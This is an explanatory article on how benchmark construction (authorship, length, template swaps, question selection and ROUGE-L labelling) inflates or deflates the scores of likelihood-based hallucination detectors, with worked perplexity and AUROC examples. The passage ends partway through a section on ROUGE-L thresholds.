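# Dataset artefacts that inflate likelihood-based hallucination detectors, and how to find and control them

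## What likelihood-based detectors read and how they are scored

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or that the material given to the model does not support. A hallucination detector is a program that scores a response, and the score should be higher when the response contains a hallucination. Some detectors use a second model to assess the response, some search for evidence, and some inspect the network's internal activations. Likelihood-based detectors use only the probabilities that a language model assigns to the response's tokens, which are words or pieces of words. These probabilities take almost no extra computation, since a model already computes them as it writes, and most commercial interfaces can return them.

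Published results for such detectors vary widely between benchmarks. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Model Generation*, Quevedo, Rivas and colleagues (2024) trained a small neural network on four numbers computed from the token probabilities of the open model GPT-J. The network reached 98% accuracy on the summarization part of HaluEval, a benchmark that pairs correct texts with deliberately false ones. On True-False, a collection of 6,084 short statements about topics such as cities, animals and chemical elements, the same method scored between 49% and 54% depending on the topic, about the same as random guessing.

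Quevedo and colleagues also found that accuracy on HaluEval rose to 99% when they removed the article and kept only the summary. Some false summaries may look wrong on their face, but surely not 99% of them, and the rest can't be checked without the article. The team looked for leaked test data, found none, and came to suspect a "probabilistic pattern" in how HaluEval's texts were produced.

### What counts as an error, and where it came from

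The two benchmarks define errors differently. A summary is wrong when the article does not support it, and a True-False statement is wrong when it is factually false. Belikova and Rykov (2026) draw this distinction between source faithfulness and factuality in *Mycelium*, a study of how detection benchmarks differ. A response can be faithful but false, as when a summary repeats an article's wrong date for a treaty, or true but unfaithful, as when the summary silently corrects the date. In a faithfulness task, the source is part of the prompt, so every probability a likelihood-based detector uses depends on it. In a pure factuality task, the model's only evidence is what it learned in training.

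Benchmarks also differ in where their errors come from. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) labelled both "organic" errors, which occurred in text sampled from a model, and "synthetic" errors, which people introduced by editing reference texts. "Synthetic" now also covers false text that a model writes on instruction, as in HaluEval. Belikova and Rykov describe intermediate cases, in which benchmarks provoke genuine errors, for instance by withholding the passage a model needs to answer a question.

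Synthetic errors tend to be easier to find than real ones. *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) tests whether models can locate mistakes in long image captions. Gemini-3-Pro-Preview's F1 score was 0.64 on synthetic errors and 0.10 on real ones, where 1 means finding every wrong token and flagging nothing else. The models ranked nearly the same on both sets, so the synthetic errors were somewhat useful for comparing models but a poor guide to how well any of them would do in practice. CH-Wang and colleagues found a related gap with classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. These classifiers worked well on the kind of data they were trained on, but those trained on synthetic errors did poorly on real ones.

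### From token probabilities to a score

Given a prompt $x$ and the response so far, a language model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these sum to one. The probability of a whole response $y$ of $T$ tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so detectors work with logarithms. Take the question "What is the capital of Australia?" and the response "It is Canberra." Suppose the response splits into four tokens, and the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "It", 0.9 to "is", 0.5 to "Canberra" and 0.8 to the full stop. In the third position, it also assigns 0.4 to "Sydney" and 0.1 to "Melbourne". With natural logarithms, the usual scores are as follows.

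| Score | Formula | Value for "It is Canberra." |
|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | $\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$ | −1.71 |
| Mean log-probability | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$ | −0.43 |
| Perplexity | $\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right)$ | 1.54 |
| Token entropy, third position | $-\sum_{v} p(v \mid y_{<t}, x)\log p(v \mid y_{<t}, x)$, over all tokens $v$ | 0.94 |

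A perplexity of 1.54 means that the response was about as hard to predict as if each token had been chosen from one and a half equally likely options. Low perplexity means the text was predictable, so a perplexity-based detector treats a high value as a warning. Every token has a probability below one, so each additional token lowers the total log-probability. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) points out that this makes longer answers look more uncertain merely because they are longer. Averaging the log-probability over tokens removes that mechanical effect.

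Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability across possible tokens at one position, regardless of which token appears there. If the response had been "It is Melbourne", the entropy at the third position would still be 0.94, but the log-probability of the city would fall from −0.69 to −2.30. A detector can average entropy over the response or use the entropy at a single position. *The First Token Knows* (2026) uses only the first token that carries content. The method takes the 100 most likely tokens at that position, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and converts their entropy into a confidence score between 0 and 1.

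In the Canberra example, the opening word is as improbable as the city's name. "Canberra." or "The capital is Canberra." would have been just as correct, so perplexity partly measures uncertainty about wording. Semantic entropy is meant to exclude that uncertainty. The method samples several answers to the same question, groups those that imply one another, and computes entropy over the groups, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested it on question answering and mathematics in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*.

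Other detectors train a classifier on the token probabilities. Quevedo and colleagues used four numbers: the lowest and average token probabilities in the response, the largest probability gap between the model's top choice and the token actually present, and the smallest probability gap between the most and least likely tokens in the vocabulary. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) keeps much more detail. It records the log-probabilities of 20 candidate tokens at every position and feeds the sequence to a recurrent network with five million parameters.

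A trained classifier can score well by using quirks in the data that would not help a fixed formula such as perplexity. A quirk improves perplexity's detection score only if it makes false text less predictable, but a classifier will learn whatever separates the labels, whether it makes false text more or less predictable and wherever it appears in the response.

### Why errors might be improbable, and why many are not

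We can expect a model to make more errors when it is uncertain. If a fact appeared often in training, the model puts most of its probability on one answer. Otherwise it spreads the probability over several plausible answers, and the one it generates is likely to be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues call such arbitrary errors confabulations. They give the example of a medical question about the drug sotorasib, for which a model, given the same instructions, sometimes named the correct target and sometimes a closely related but wrong one.

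The argument fails when the model has learned something false. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not help with answers that are consistently wrong, such as common misconceptions absorbed from training data. The model assigns high probability to the false answer, and repeated samples agree on it.

A model can give a wrong answer with high certainty even when it can produce the right one. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) first identified questions that a model answered correctly and consistently when asked directly. They then asked the same questions in differently worded, non-manipulative prompts and collected the wrong answers. Between 9% and 43% of these errors came with high certainty. The earlier *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that such errors recur across settings, which makes them hard to dismiss as noise.

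Correct answers can also be improbable, because the question allows many phrasings or the right answer is a rare name. The probabilities of true and false answers should therefore overlap considerably, and a detector that separates them almost perfectly on probability alone needs explaining. One possible explanation is who wrote the text.

### Own and supplied responses

When a detector reads the probabilities of the model that wrote the response, they show how likely each token was relative to the alternatives when the model generated it. A low value means that the model could easily have written something different. This is the setting in which the argument from missing knowledge makes sense.

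Many benchmarks supply responses written by people or other models. To score one, researchers feed it through the scoring model token by token and record the probability of each token, regardless of what the model would have written next. This is called teacher forcing (Quevedo and colleagues call it force decoding). The formulas stay the same, but the score now measures how expected the text is, and text can be unexpected for many reasons besides being false. It may be in an unusual register, spell out what the scoring model would have left implicit, or come from a writer with other habits.

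*Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025), a paper on training vision-language models, reports that a model gives higher probability to completions it generated itself, and that the probability may approach zero for text from a sufficiently different source. *Teacher Should Think Ahead* (2026) tracked a "teacher" model's entropy from a fixed point in a text along two continuations, one written by the teacher and one by a "student" model. Entropy fell with each step along the teacher's own text, but there was no comparable fall along the student's. A model's certainty therefore depends partly on who wrote the text, regardless of whether the text is true.

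This distinction differs from the one between organic and synthetic errors. A synthetic hallucination is nearly always a supplied response. Even when the scoring model wrote it, the model had been told to write something false, and the detector usually reads the response after the plain question, without that instruction. An organic hallucination is a supplied response when the detector reads a substitute model instead of the one that made the mistake. Belikova and Rykov argue that using a substitute changes the signal, and that researchers should report it and not treat it as equivalent to having access to the original model.

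Quevedo and colleagues report evidence that seems to point the other way. They also tested their method on HELM, a set of 3,582 sentences that several models wrote as continuations of Wikipedia articles, labelled for hallucination. On the sentences by GPT-J, a classifier using GPT-J's own probabilities scored 0.808 (area under the precision-recall curve), and one using Llama-2-Chat-7B's probabilities scored 0.855. The comparison is imperfect because they trained each classifier on sentences by the other models, so the one using GPT-J's probabilities was trained on supplied responses and tested on GPT-J's own. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that supplied responses hold no usable signal.

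### AUROC

Accuracy depends on where one sets the threshold between "fine" and "hallucinated", so most papers report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Despite the name it has a simple reading as a probability:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s_h > s_c)$$

where $s_h$ is the detector's score for a randomly chosen hallucinated response and $s_c$ its score for a randomly chosen correct one. A tie counts as half.

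Suppose a detector uses perplexity and gives three hallucinated answers scores of 3.1, 2.4 and 1.3, and three correct answers scores of 1.9, 1.5 and 1.2. That makes nine pairs of one hallucinated and one correct answer. The hallucinated answers at 3.1 and 2.4 each score higher than all three correct ones. The one at 1.3, a confident error, scores higher only than the correct answer at 1.2. Seven of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78.

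AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the responses, so replacing perplexity with its logarithm doesn't change it. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used perplexity to score the open model Qwen3-8B's own responses. The AUROC ranged from 0.51 on one set of programming tasks to 0.79 on a test of calling software tools, and averaged 0.65 over 17 datasets.

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, but a detector that scores lower can still be useful if the sign of its scores is reversed. Reversing the sign of the six scores above lowers their AUROC to 2/9, or 0.22, without changing the information they hold. A detector with an AUROC of 0.05 puts nearly every pair in the wrong order, and reversing the sign gives 0.95. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) report that a detector based on the variance of internal activations scored 0.27 on a dataset of popular misconceptions and 0.73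 with its sign reversed. They attribute this to models repeating familiar myths with little variation.

A researcher has to choose the direction on data outside the test set, as Li and colleagues do with training labels for one of their detectors. A direction that changes between benchmarks is a bad sign, because a user with unlabelled text can't know which one applies. For perplexity, an AUROC near 0 means that the false responses are more predictable than the true ones. The argument from missing knowledge predicts the opposite, so such a result strongly suggests that the way the dataset was made is affecting the scores.

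A value of 0.5 means that the score does not usefully rank true answers against false ones, but a trained classifier may still find a pattern, for example if false answers cluster at both extremes of perplexity and true ones in the middle. On HaluEval, Hussain and Kantarcioglu got 0.49 from the mean log-probability alone and 0.87 from a classifier trained on several statistics of the same log-probabilities. On RAGTruth, where the errors are organic, both methods scored 0.52.

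### Artefacts

An artefact is a pattern that predicts the label in a dataset because of how people made the dataset, and it may not hold elsewhere. If one author wrote all the true answers and a chatbot wrote all the false ones, the chatbot's style is an artefact. Even careful authors can create artefacts. Longer answers have more room for mistakes, so length may help predict errors in ordinary use, but in a benchmark whose author padded the false answers, length predicts the label mostly because of the padding.

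For this reason, Belikova and Rykov treat a score as describing a detector and a benchmark together. The 98% on HaluEval describes one such pair. It would be evidence that probability tracks truth only if it held up under changes that disturb the cue without affecting the truth of the responses, such as comparing only answers of similar length and style, or testing on errors that the scoring model made itself. Shapiro and colleagues made a limited check of this kind. On their test set, length alone gave an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.72 for their detector, so length is unlikely to be the main source of the score, but the check does not rule out other cues.

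A genuine signal should also weaken when the detector loses the information it supposedly depends on. On HELM, it mostly did. When Quevedo and colleagues removed the text that the sentences continued, the detector's score on sentences written by the model OPT, using OPT's own probabilities, fell from 0.864 to 0.777. But on HaluEval's summaries, the same change raised accuracy with GPT-J from 98% to 99%.

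## How the writing of the examples puts the label into the probabilities

A classifier could sort HaluEval's summaries almost perfectly without the article, so the cue has to be in the summaries. The quickest way to look for it is to read how the benchmark's makers produced each class of example. Any step that only the true texts or only the false texts went through can affect their token probabilities. HaluEval's question-answering part is a good place to start, because its makers published their instructions.

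### How HaluEval pairs a true answer with a false one

*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) uses 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The correct answers are HotpotQA's human-written reference answers, which are short, often just a name or a date.

ChatGPT wrote the false answers. Its prompt included the question, the right answer and some relevant background, with an instruction to write an answer that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect". The prompt described four ways of going wrong: contradicting the background text, misunderstanding the question, answering at the wrong level of detail, and drawing a conclusion that the text does not support. One worked example was a question about which highway gives access to a road in Kentucky, with U.S. Highway 60 as the right answer and U.S. Highway 70 as the false one. The false answer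 could have only about five more words than the right one.

ChatGPT wrote two false answers to each question, one after receiving the whole instruction at once and the other after the team taught it the instruction piece by piece in a conversation. The team then had ChatGPT judge the two, telling it to choose the best and correct answer. The worked example in the judging instruction showed a right answer next to a wrong one, but in the real task both answers were wrong. The team expected ChatGPT to pick the falsehood closest to the truth, and its choice went into the benchmark. The correct answers went through none of these steps.

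The procedure was meant to produce hard examples, and it did so for a model that judges the content. When Li, Cheng and colleagues showed ChatGPT a question and an answer and asked whether the answer was hallucinated, it was right 62.59% of the time. Accuracy fell to 49.19% when they also gave it the true answer for contrast. They suggest that the false answers are very similar to the real ones, which may well be true of their subject matter but isn't true of their form.

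### What the procedure leaves in the text

The most visible difference is length. *Chainpoll* (2023), which proposes another detection method, reports that HaluEval's false answers average 66 characters and its correct ones 14. It also reports that 90% of the correct answers have fewer than 25 characters, compared with 5% of the false ones. Labelling answers under 25 characters correct and all others false would therefore be right about 92% of the time. (*Chainpoll* describes the correct answers as ordinary ChatGPT output, but the HaluEval paper says they are HotpotQA's reference answers.)

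The five-word allowance explains part of the gap, since adding five words to a two-word answer more than triples its length. But 52 extra characters is eight or nine English words, so ChatGPT seems to have exceeded the limit as well.

Length brings other differences with it, and each of them affects the probabilities.

| Difference | Correct answers | False answers | Likely effect on the probabilities |
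|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | People | ChatGPT | Other language models find a chatbot's wording easier to predict |
| Length | 14 characters on average | 66 characters on average | Each extra token lowers the total log-probability |
| Phrasing | A bare name, date or phrase | Room to repeat words from the question | Repeated words are easy to predict and raise the average |
| Completeness | Usually a fragment | Long enough for a full sentence | Grammar makes many of a sentence's tokens nearly certain |

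One of HaluEval's questions asks which political party the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972 belonged to. The right answer is "Conservative" and the false one is "Labour Party", so this pair is fairly well matched. A false answer of average length would look more like "He was a member of the Labour Party when he opened the centre." The only wrong word is "Labour", and many of the others are easy to predict. "Of the" is almost certain after "member", and "opened the centre" comes from the question. The correct answer has no predictable words to offset the less predictable party name. A model that would normally begin its reply with "He" or "The" may even give a bare party name a low probability. Perplexity could easily rank the correct answer as more suspicious than the longer false one, whichever party the man belonged to.

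Research on recognizing machine-written text gives an idea of how much the writer affects perplexity. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) compared people's answers with ChatGPT's in one collection, and with those of the open model Mistral-7B in another. It matched each human answer with a model's answer within 20% of its word count, so length could explain little of the difference. It computed perplexity with five fairly small models from the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families, none of which had written any of the answers. The median perplexity of the machine-written text was 0.24 to 0.45 times that of the human text. With the smallest GPT-2 model, the median was 11.35 for ChatGPT's answers and 44.31 for people's.

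Perplexity alone distinguished the people's answers from the chatbot's with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.93, although the labels recorded only who wrote each answer, not whether it was true. If a benchmark used the people's answers as its true examples and the chatbot's as its false ones, a hallucination detector that flags high perplexity would have an AUROC of about 0.09, or 0.91 with the sign reversed. The exact figures don't carry over to HaluEval, whose answers are much shorter, but its true answers were also written by people and its false ones by a chatbot.

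HaluEval's filter, which was applied to the false answers but not to the human ones, may add to the effect. ChatGPT selected the false answer that was more convincing, and text selected this way by one language model is probably also more predictable to others.

### How length alone can produce a perfect score

For example, a correct answer might have 2 tokens, each with a log-probability of −1.0, and a false answer might have 12 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.4.

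| | Correct answer | False answer | Which looks hallucinated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 2 | 12 | |
| Mean log-probability | −1.0 | −0.4 | |
| Total log-probability | −2.0 | −4.8 | The false one |
| Perplexity | 2.72 | 1.49 | The correct one |

If every true and every false answer in a benchmark looked like this, a detector using total log-probability would have an AUROC of 1 and a detector using perplexity would have an AUROC of 0. Both results come from the format of the answers. If the format stayed the same but the short answers were false and the long ones true, the scores would not change and the two AUROCs would swap.

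Averaging over tokens removes the mechanical penalty for length, but short and long answers still aren't comparable, because they contain different mixtures of tokens. Suppose the false answer consists of 2 tokens that name the wrong person, at −1.4 each, and 10 tokens of ordinary sentence, at −0.2 each. The total is again −4.8 and the mean −0.4. The model assigns the false name a lower log-probability per token than the true one, −1.4 compared with −1.0, and a hallucination detector is supposed to use this difference. But the ten ordinary tokens raise the false answer's mean above the true answer's, so perplexity wrongly favours the false answer.

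Scores based on extremes also depend on length. Suppose every token, in true and false answers alike, has a 10% chance of having a probability below 0.05. A 2-token answer then contains at least one such token 19% of the time ($1 - 0.9^2$), and a 12-token answer 72% of the time ($1 - 0.9^{12}$). A detector that scores responses by their lowest token probability will usually rate the longer answer as more likely to be hallucinated. Three of the four features in Quevedo and colleagues' classifier are a minimum or maximum over the response.

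### What early classifiers scored

For each task in HaluEval, Quevedo and colleagues split the 10,000 pairs into 20,000 examples, trained on a tenth of them and tested on the rest. They repeated this with seven scoring models, feeding each one the response with and without the article or question that came before it. Their neural network's accuracy with six of those models is below.

| Scoring model | Summaries with the article | Summaries alone | Answers with the question | Answers alone |
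|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 98% | 99% | 77% | 73% |
| OPT-6.7B | 98% | 99% | 79% | 76% |
| BART | 77% | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| GPT-2 | 82% | 90% | 82% | 78% |
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 67% | 77% | 73% | 75% |
| Gemma-7B | 51% | 57% | 76% | 79% |

A classifier given four numbers computed from BART's probabilities labelled 95% of the answers correctly, on a task where ChatGPT's own judgement was right 63% of the time. The pattern was simple enough that logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary, reached 94% with the same numbers.

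On the summaries, GPT-2, an old and small model, beat both Llama-2-Chat and Gemma, and Gemma did no better than guessing. This is hard to explain if low probability meant that a claim conflicted with facts the model had learned, because models that had learned more should then have been better detectors. Accuracy on the summaries also rose for all of these models, not just GPT-J, when the article was missing.

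Quevedo and colleagues also trained classifiers on one number at a time. For the summaries with GPT-J, the average token probability alone reached 98%, while each of the other three numbers reached about 50%. So the label leaked through the summary's overall predictability. The true summaries come from the CNN/Daily Mail news collection and the false ones from ChatGPT. The leak probably ran in the direction that authorship would suggest, since in their logistic regression with GPT-J, a higher average probability greatly raised the odds that a summary would count as hallucinated.

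Another possible explanation for BART's result is that the model had seen many of the true summaries during training, since the version tested had learned to summarize from CNN/Daily Mail. Such exposure makes true text more predictable, which is easy to mistake for knowledge of the facts. *Chainpoll* mentions a similar problem in a different dataset, which it rejected partly because some of the non-hallucinated examples were Wikipedia pages that the model had memorized word for word.

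Scores were lower on the dialogue part of HaluEval, where the best accuracy was 67% even though people also wrote the true responses and ChatGPT the false ones. A difference in authorship therefore doesn't guarantee a near-perfect score. We can identify suspect cues from how a dataset was built, but we have to measure how strong they are.

The high scores did not extend to True-False. When Quevedo and colleagues trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, BART's accuracy was between 38% and 54%, no better than GPT-J's. They trained a new classifier each time, so the result doesn't show how one trained on HaluEval would perform on other data. It does show that the same four numbers were no longer useful for texts produced by another process. They recommended testing future supervised detectors on data like True-False, or on data where a quick method like theirs had found no clear pattern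 in the probabilities.

### How a large writer effect hides a small truth effect

Suppose a detector's scores follow a normal distribution in each class, with the same standard deviation, and that the average for hallucinated responses is $d$ standard deviations higher than the average for correct ones. If we draw one response from each class, the difference between their scores is also normally distributed, with mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

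$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s_h - s_c > 0) = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. Now let $d$ be the sum of two effects, one from the falsehood itself and one from the way the false examples were written.

| Truth effect | Writer effect | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | −3 | 0.03 |
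| 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.50 |

A truth effect of 0.3 standard deviations is small but real, and gives an AUROC of 0.58 on its own. Added to a writer effect of 3, it raises the AUROC only from 0.98 to 0.99, so you can't tell from the final score whether the detector responds to truth at all. In the fourth row the writer effect has the opposite sign, as it might for perplexity when a chatbot wrote the falsehoods, and the detector looks terrible even though the truth effect is the same. In the last row the two effects cancel, and a detector with some real ability looks useless.

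The formula can also convert an AUROC into a difference in standard deviations. The writer effect that Baidya and colleagues measured, an AUROC of about 0.91, corresponds to 1.9 standard deviations. Perplexity's average AUROC of 0.65 on a model's own responses in OpenHalDet corresponds to about half a standard deviation. Real scores are rarely normal, so these conversions are rough, but they suggest that authorship can easily affect scores a few times as much as truth does.

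### When one model writes both classes

One remedy is to have the same writer produce both the true and the false examples. HaluEval contains a set like this. Besides the 30,000 false texts written on request, Li, Cheng and colleagues collected ChatGPT's ordinary responses to 5,000 user requests and had three people check each response. They found hallucinations in 977 (19.5%). On this set, the classifier of Quevedo and colleagues reached 81% accuracy, while answering "no hallucination" every time would give 80.5%. The classifier's F1 score for finding hallucinations was 1%, and training on equal numbers of both classes helped little.

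The cue that worked so well on the summaries was therefore gone when ChatGPT wrote every response and people labelled them. Authorship may not be the only reason. The team had kept the requests for which three ChatGPT responses differed most from one another. If ChatGPT's uncertainty was high on nearly all of these requests, it would be a poor guide to which responses were wrong. Another possible reason is that the probabilities came from substitute models rather than ChatGPT.

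Using a single writer doesn't help if the writer gets different instructions for each class. Phantom is a benchmark of questions about American companies' filings. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote both its faithful and its hallucinated answers. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) examined 15,443 pairs of these answers in *Beyond Binary Detection* and found a large difference in length between the two classes.

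| Words per answer | Hallucinated | Faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 76.5 | 35.0 |
| Shortest | 28 | 1 |
| 25th percentile | 55 | 2 |
| Median | 67 | 25 |
| 75th percentile | 88 | 55 |

At least a quarter of the faithful answers have two words or fewer, while every hallucinated answer has at least 28. About three quarters of the hallucinated answers have 55 words or more, and about three quarters of the faithful ones have 55 or fewer. Phantom places the same question in contexts of several lengths, so many of the 15,443 pairs probably repeat the same answers. That would leave fewer independent examples, but the difference in length is still far too large to be due to chance.

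For a likelihood-based detector, variation in how closely faithful answers follow the filing's wording matters as much as their average length. Chen and colleagues found that many faithful answers quote the filing almost word for word, others paraphrase it loosely, and hallucinated answers mostly fall in between. A model with the filing in its prompt should assign high probability to near-quotations and much lower probability to loose paraphrases. Faithful answers might then have both the lowest and the highest perplexities, a pattern that a trained classifier could use.

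Some of the length difference may be natural. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that when models answer questions normally and another model judges correctness, wrong answers also tend to be longer and vary more in length. A benchmark with no length difference might be unrealistic. But in Phantom and HaluEval, the size of the difference reflects what the builders asked the model to write, so there's no reason to expect a difference of the same size in a model's everyday errors.

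### Swapping values in a template

Another way to avoid differences in style is to build true and false statements from the same sentence. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, made most of the True-False dataset this way. For five of its six topics, they started from a table, such as one listing each chemical element with its atomic number, symbol and standard state. A true statement combines an element with its own value, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". For the false version, they took the value from another row chosen at random, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". If the two values were the same, they drew again.

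This removes differences in authorship and phrasing, and most of the difference in length. It also largely preserves the mix of values, since the false values come from the same column as the true ones. But the rule about drawing again creates a leak. In a table of 80 solid elements and 20 gases, "solid" appears in 80 of the true statements. In the false statements, every solid must be called a gas and every gas a solid, so "solid" appears in only 20. Someone who knows no chemistry could call every statement with "solid" true and be right 80% of the time. The leak favours likelihood-based detectors, because a common value is usually more probable. It disappears for atomic numbers, where each value occurs only once.

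Random swaps can also produce nonsense. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) give the example "The zebra uses flying for locomotion" in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* A language model can assign that sentence a low probability without encoding much about zebras, and would hardly ever generate it by mistake, so they prefer substitutes that are plausible under the model itself.

Both problems should make detection easier, yet Quevedo and colleagues did no better than chance on True-False, probably because the statements differ in so many ways unrelated to truth. Azaria and Mitchell illustrate this with the probabilities that the open model OPT-6.7B gave to whole sentences. The true sentence "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" was about 60 times as probable as the false sentence "Kevin Durant is a baseball player". But the false sentence "Humans don't need water" was about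 400,000 times as probable as the true sentence "H2O is water, which is essential for humans", mainly because it is shorter and uses more common words. "The Earth is flat" was also far more probable than "The world is round and rotates".

AUROC compares every false statement with every true one, including statements about different subjects. Suppose the true version always has a log-probability 2 higher than its false partner, but the log-probabilities of different subjects vary with a standard deviation of 10. Then $d$ is 0.2 and the AUROC is only 0.56, although comparing the two versions within each pair would identify the true one every time. Azaria and Mitchell tried to cancel out differences between subjects by placing each statement after "It is true that" and then after "It is false that". They checked which opening made the statement more probable. This method had an average accuracy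 of 56%, and 69% on statements about companies. A low score on a template dataset can therefore underestimate how much the probabilities reveal about truth, while the high scores on HaluEval can overestimate it.

### Replacing masked words

A language model made the substitutions in HADES, a dataset of edited Wikipedia passages. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Token-level Reference-free Hallucination Detection Benchmark for Free-form Text Generation*, hid words and names in each passage, starting from the third sentence. BERT then filled each gap from its ten most likely options, excluding the original word. They made 20 versions of each passage and kept the one with the lowest perplexity under GPT-2.

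A substitution can leave a passage's meaning intact, as when "working in" becomes "employed by", or make the passage false, as when "retirement" becomes "death" in a sentence about pensions. At least four people compared each edited phrase with the original text and labelled it as a hallucination or not. BERT therefore generated the edited words in both classes, and the labels depend on how each edit affected the meaning. This design is better controlled than HaluEval's.

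The selection of examples still affected the dataset. In the first rounds of labelling, about 90% of the edits were hallucinations. To get a more balanced and more difficult set, Liu and colleagues trained a detector on the labels collected so far, used it to choose what people would label next, and discarded edits that were too easy for it to classify. After 14 rounds, they had 10,954 examples, 54.5% of them hallucinations.

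In the finished dataset, the hallucinated phrases had an average probability under BERT 4.5 times that of the harmless ones. Liu and colleagues call this counter-intuitive and suggest that machine-generated text is often overconfident. The way they picked the examples could also explain it, because keeping the lowest-perplexity version of each passage and dropping the obvious errors removes many of the falsehoods that look improbable. The averages are also unreliable, since the probabilities vary far more within each class than between the two.

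Entropy was higher for hallucinations, as expected, averaging 2.58 compared with 1.78 for harmless edits. Assuming normal distributions with the spreads that Liu and colleagues report, this gives an AUROC of about 0.67. But part of that separation could come from the kinds of words edited. About two thirds of the edited verbs were harmless, whereas over 90% of the edited names, dates and similar items were hallucinations. Many names can fit the same gap, so entropy there tends to be high whether or not the chosen name is right. A detector could therefore do reasonably well on HADES by identifying whether the edited phrase is a name.

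### Choosing questions that models get wrong

A benchmark can leak its labels even when people write every answer, if the builders choose the questions by looking at a model's mistakes. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built *TruthfulQA* to test whether models repeat common misconceptions, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. They wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly, tried them on the largest version of GPT-3, and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. With that experience, they wrote another 380 without testing them. They also wrote true and false reference answers for all 817.

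Suppose there are 1,000 candidate questions, each with one true and one false answer, and the model gives the true answer a higher probability on 700 of them. The builders then remove 600 questions that the model reliably gets right. Of the 400 that remain, the true answer is more probable on 100 and the false one on 300. The selection lowers the accuracy of choosing the more probable answer from 70% to 25%, although the model hasn't changed.

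The results on TruthfulQA are consistent with this. In a multiple-choice version, Lin and colleagues computed the probability of each reference answer and measured the true answers' share of the total. Most models scored below chance, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. The 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, for example, did 12% worse than a related model with 125 million parameters. Lin and colleagues had expected something like this, because a larger model learns its training text more thoroughly, including the misconceptions. Their measure uses the probability of whole answers, so differences in length between the true and false references could also affect the scores.

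*Benchmark Inflation* (2024) provides some evidence that the selection of questions matters, as well as their subject. Two GPT-3 models, Babbage-002 and Davinci-002, did significantly better on the questions that Lin and colleagues had not filtered than on the ones they had. The unfiltered questions are not a neutral sample either, because they also target misconceptions and Lin and colleagues wrote them after seeing where GPT-3 failed.

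A perplexity-based detector that scores below 0.5 on TruthfulQA may therefore be working as designed. It treats more probable answers as more likely to be true, and the benchmark's builders looked for questions on which a model's probable answer is false. Reversing the sign of the detector's output would improve its score on TruthfulQA but make it worse on ordinary questions, where the more probable answer is more often true.

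## Checking whether the labelling rule shares a bias with the detector

A benchmark can avoid the differences in length and style that authors introduce when writing examples by having one model answer ordinary questions and labelling the answers afterwards. Every text is then the model's own response, and the errors occur naturally. Human labelling is slow and expensive, so most benchmarks use a program that compares each answer with a short reference answer. If the program wrongly rejects the same correct answers that a detector flags as hallucinations, these shared mistakes inflate the detector's score.

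### How ROUGE-L turns a long answer into a wrong one

Many benchmarks use ROUGE-L, a measure from 2004 for scoring summaries. It looks for the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference, ignoring any words in between. If that sequence has $\ell$ words, the answer $n$ words and the reference $m$ words, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\ell}{n}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\ell}{m}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\ell}{n+m}$$

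F1 combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. Researchers choose a threshold and count every answer below it as hallucinated. There is no standard threshold. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier papers that used 0.3 and others that used 0.5.

*The Illusion of Progress* gives an example of what can go wrong. The question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, the reference answer is "1813", and the model replies with a full sentence. The table compares that reply with other possible answers, using a threshold of 0.3.

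| Answer | Words | F1 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1813 | 1 | 1.00 | Correct |
| It was published in 1813. | 5 | 0.33 | Correct |
| The novel was published in 1813. | 6 | 0.29 | Hallucinated |
| Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813. | 12 | 0.15 | Hallucinated |
| 1811 | 1 | 0.00 | Hallucinated |

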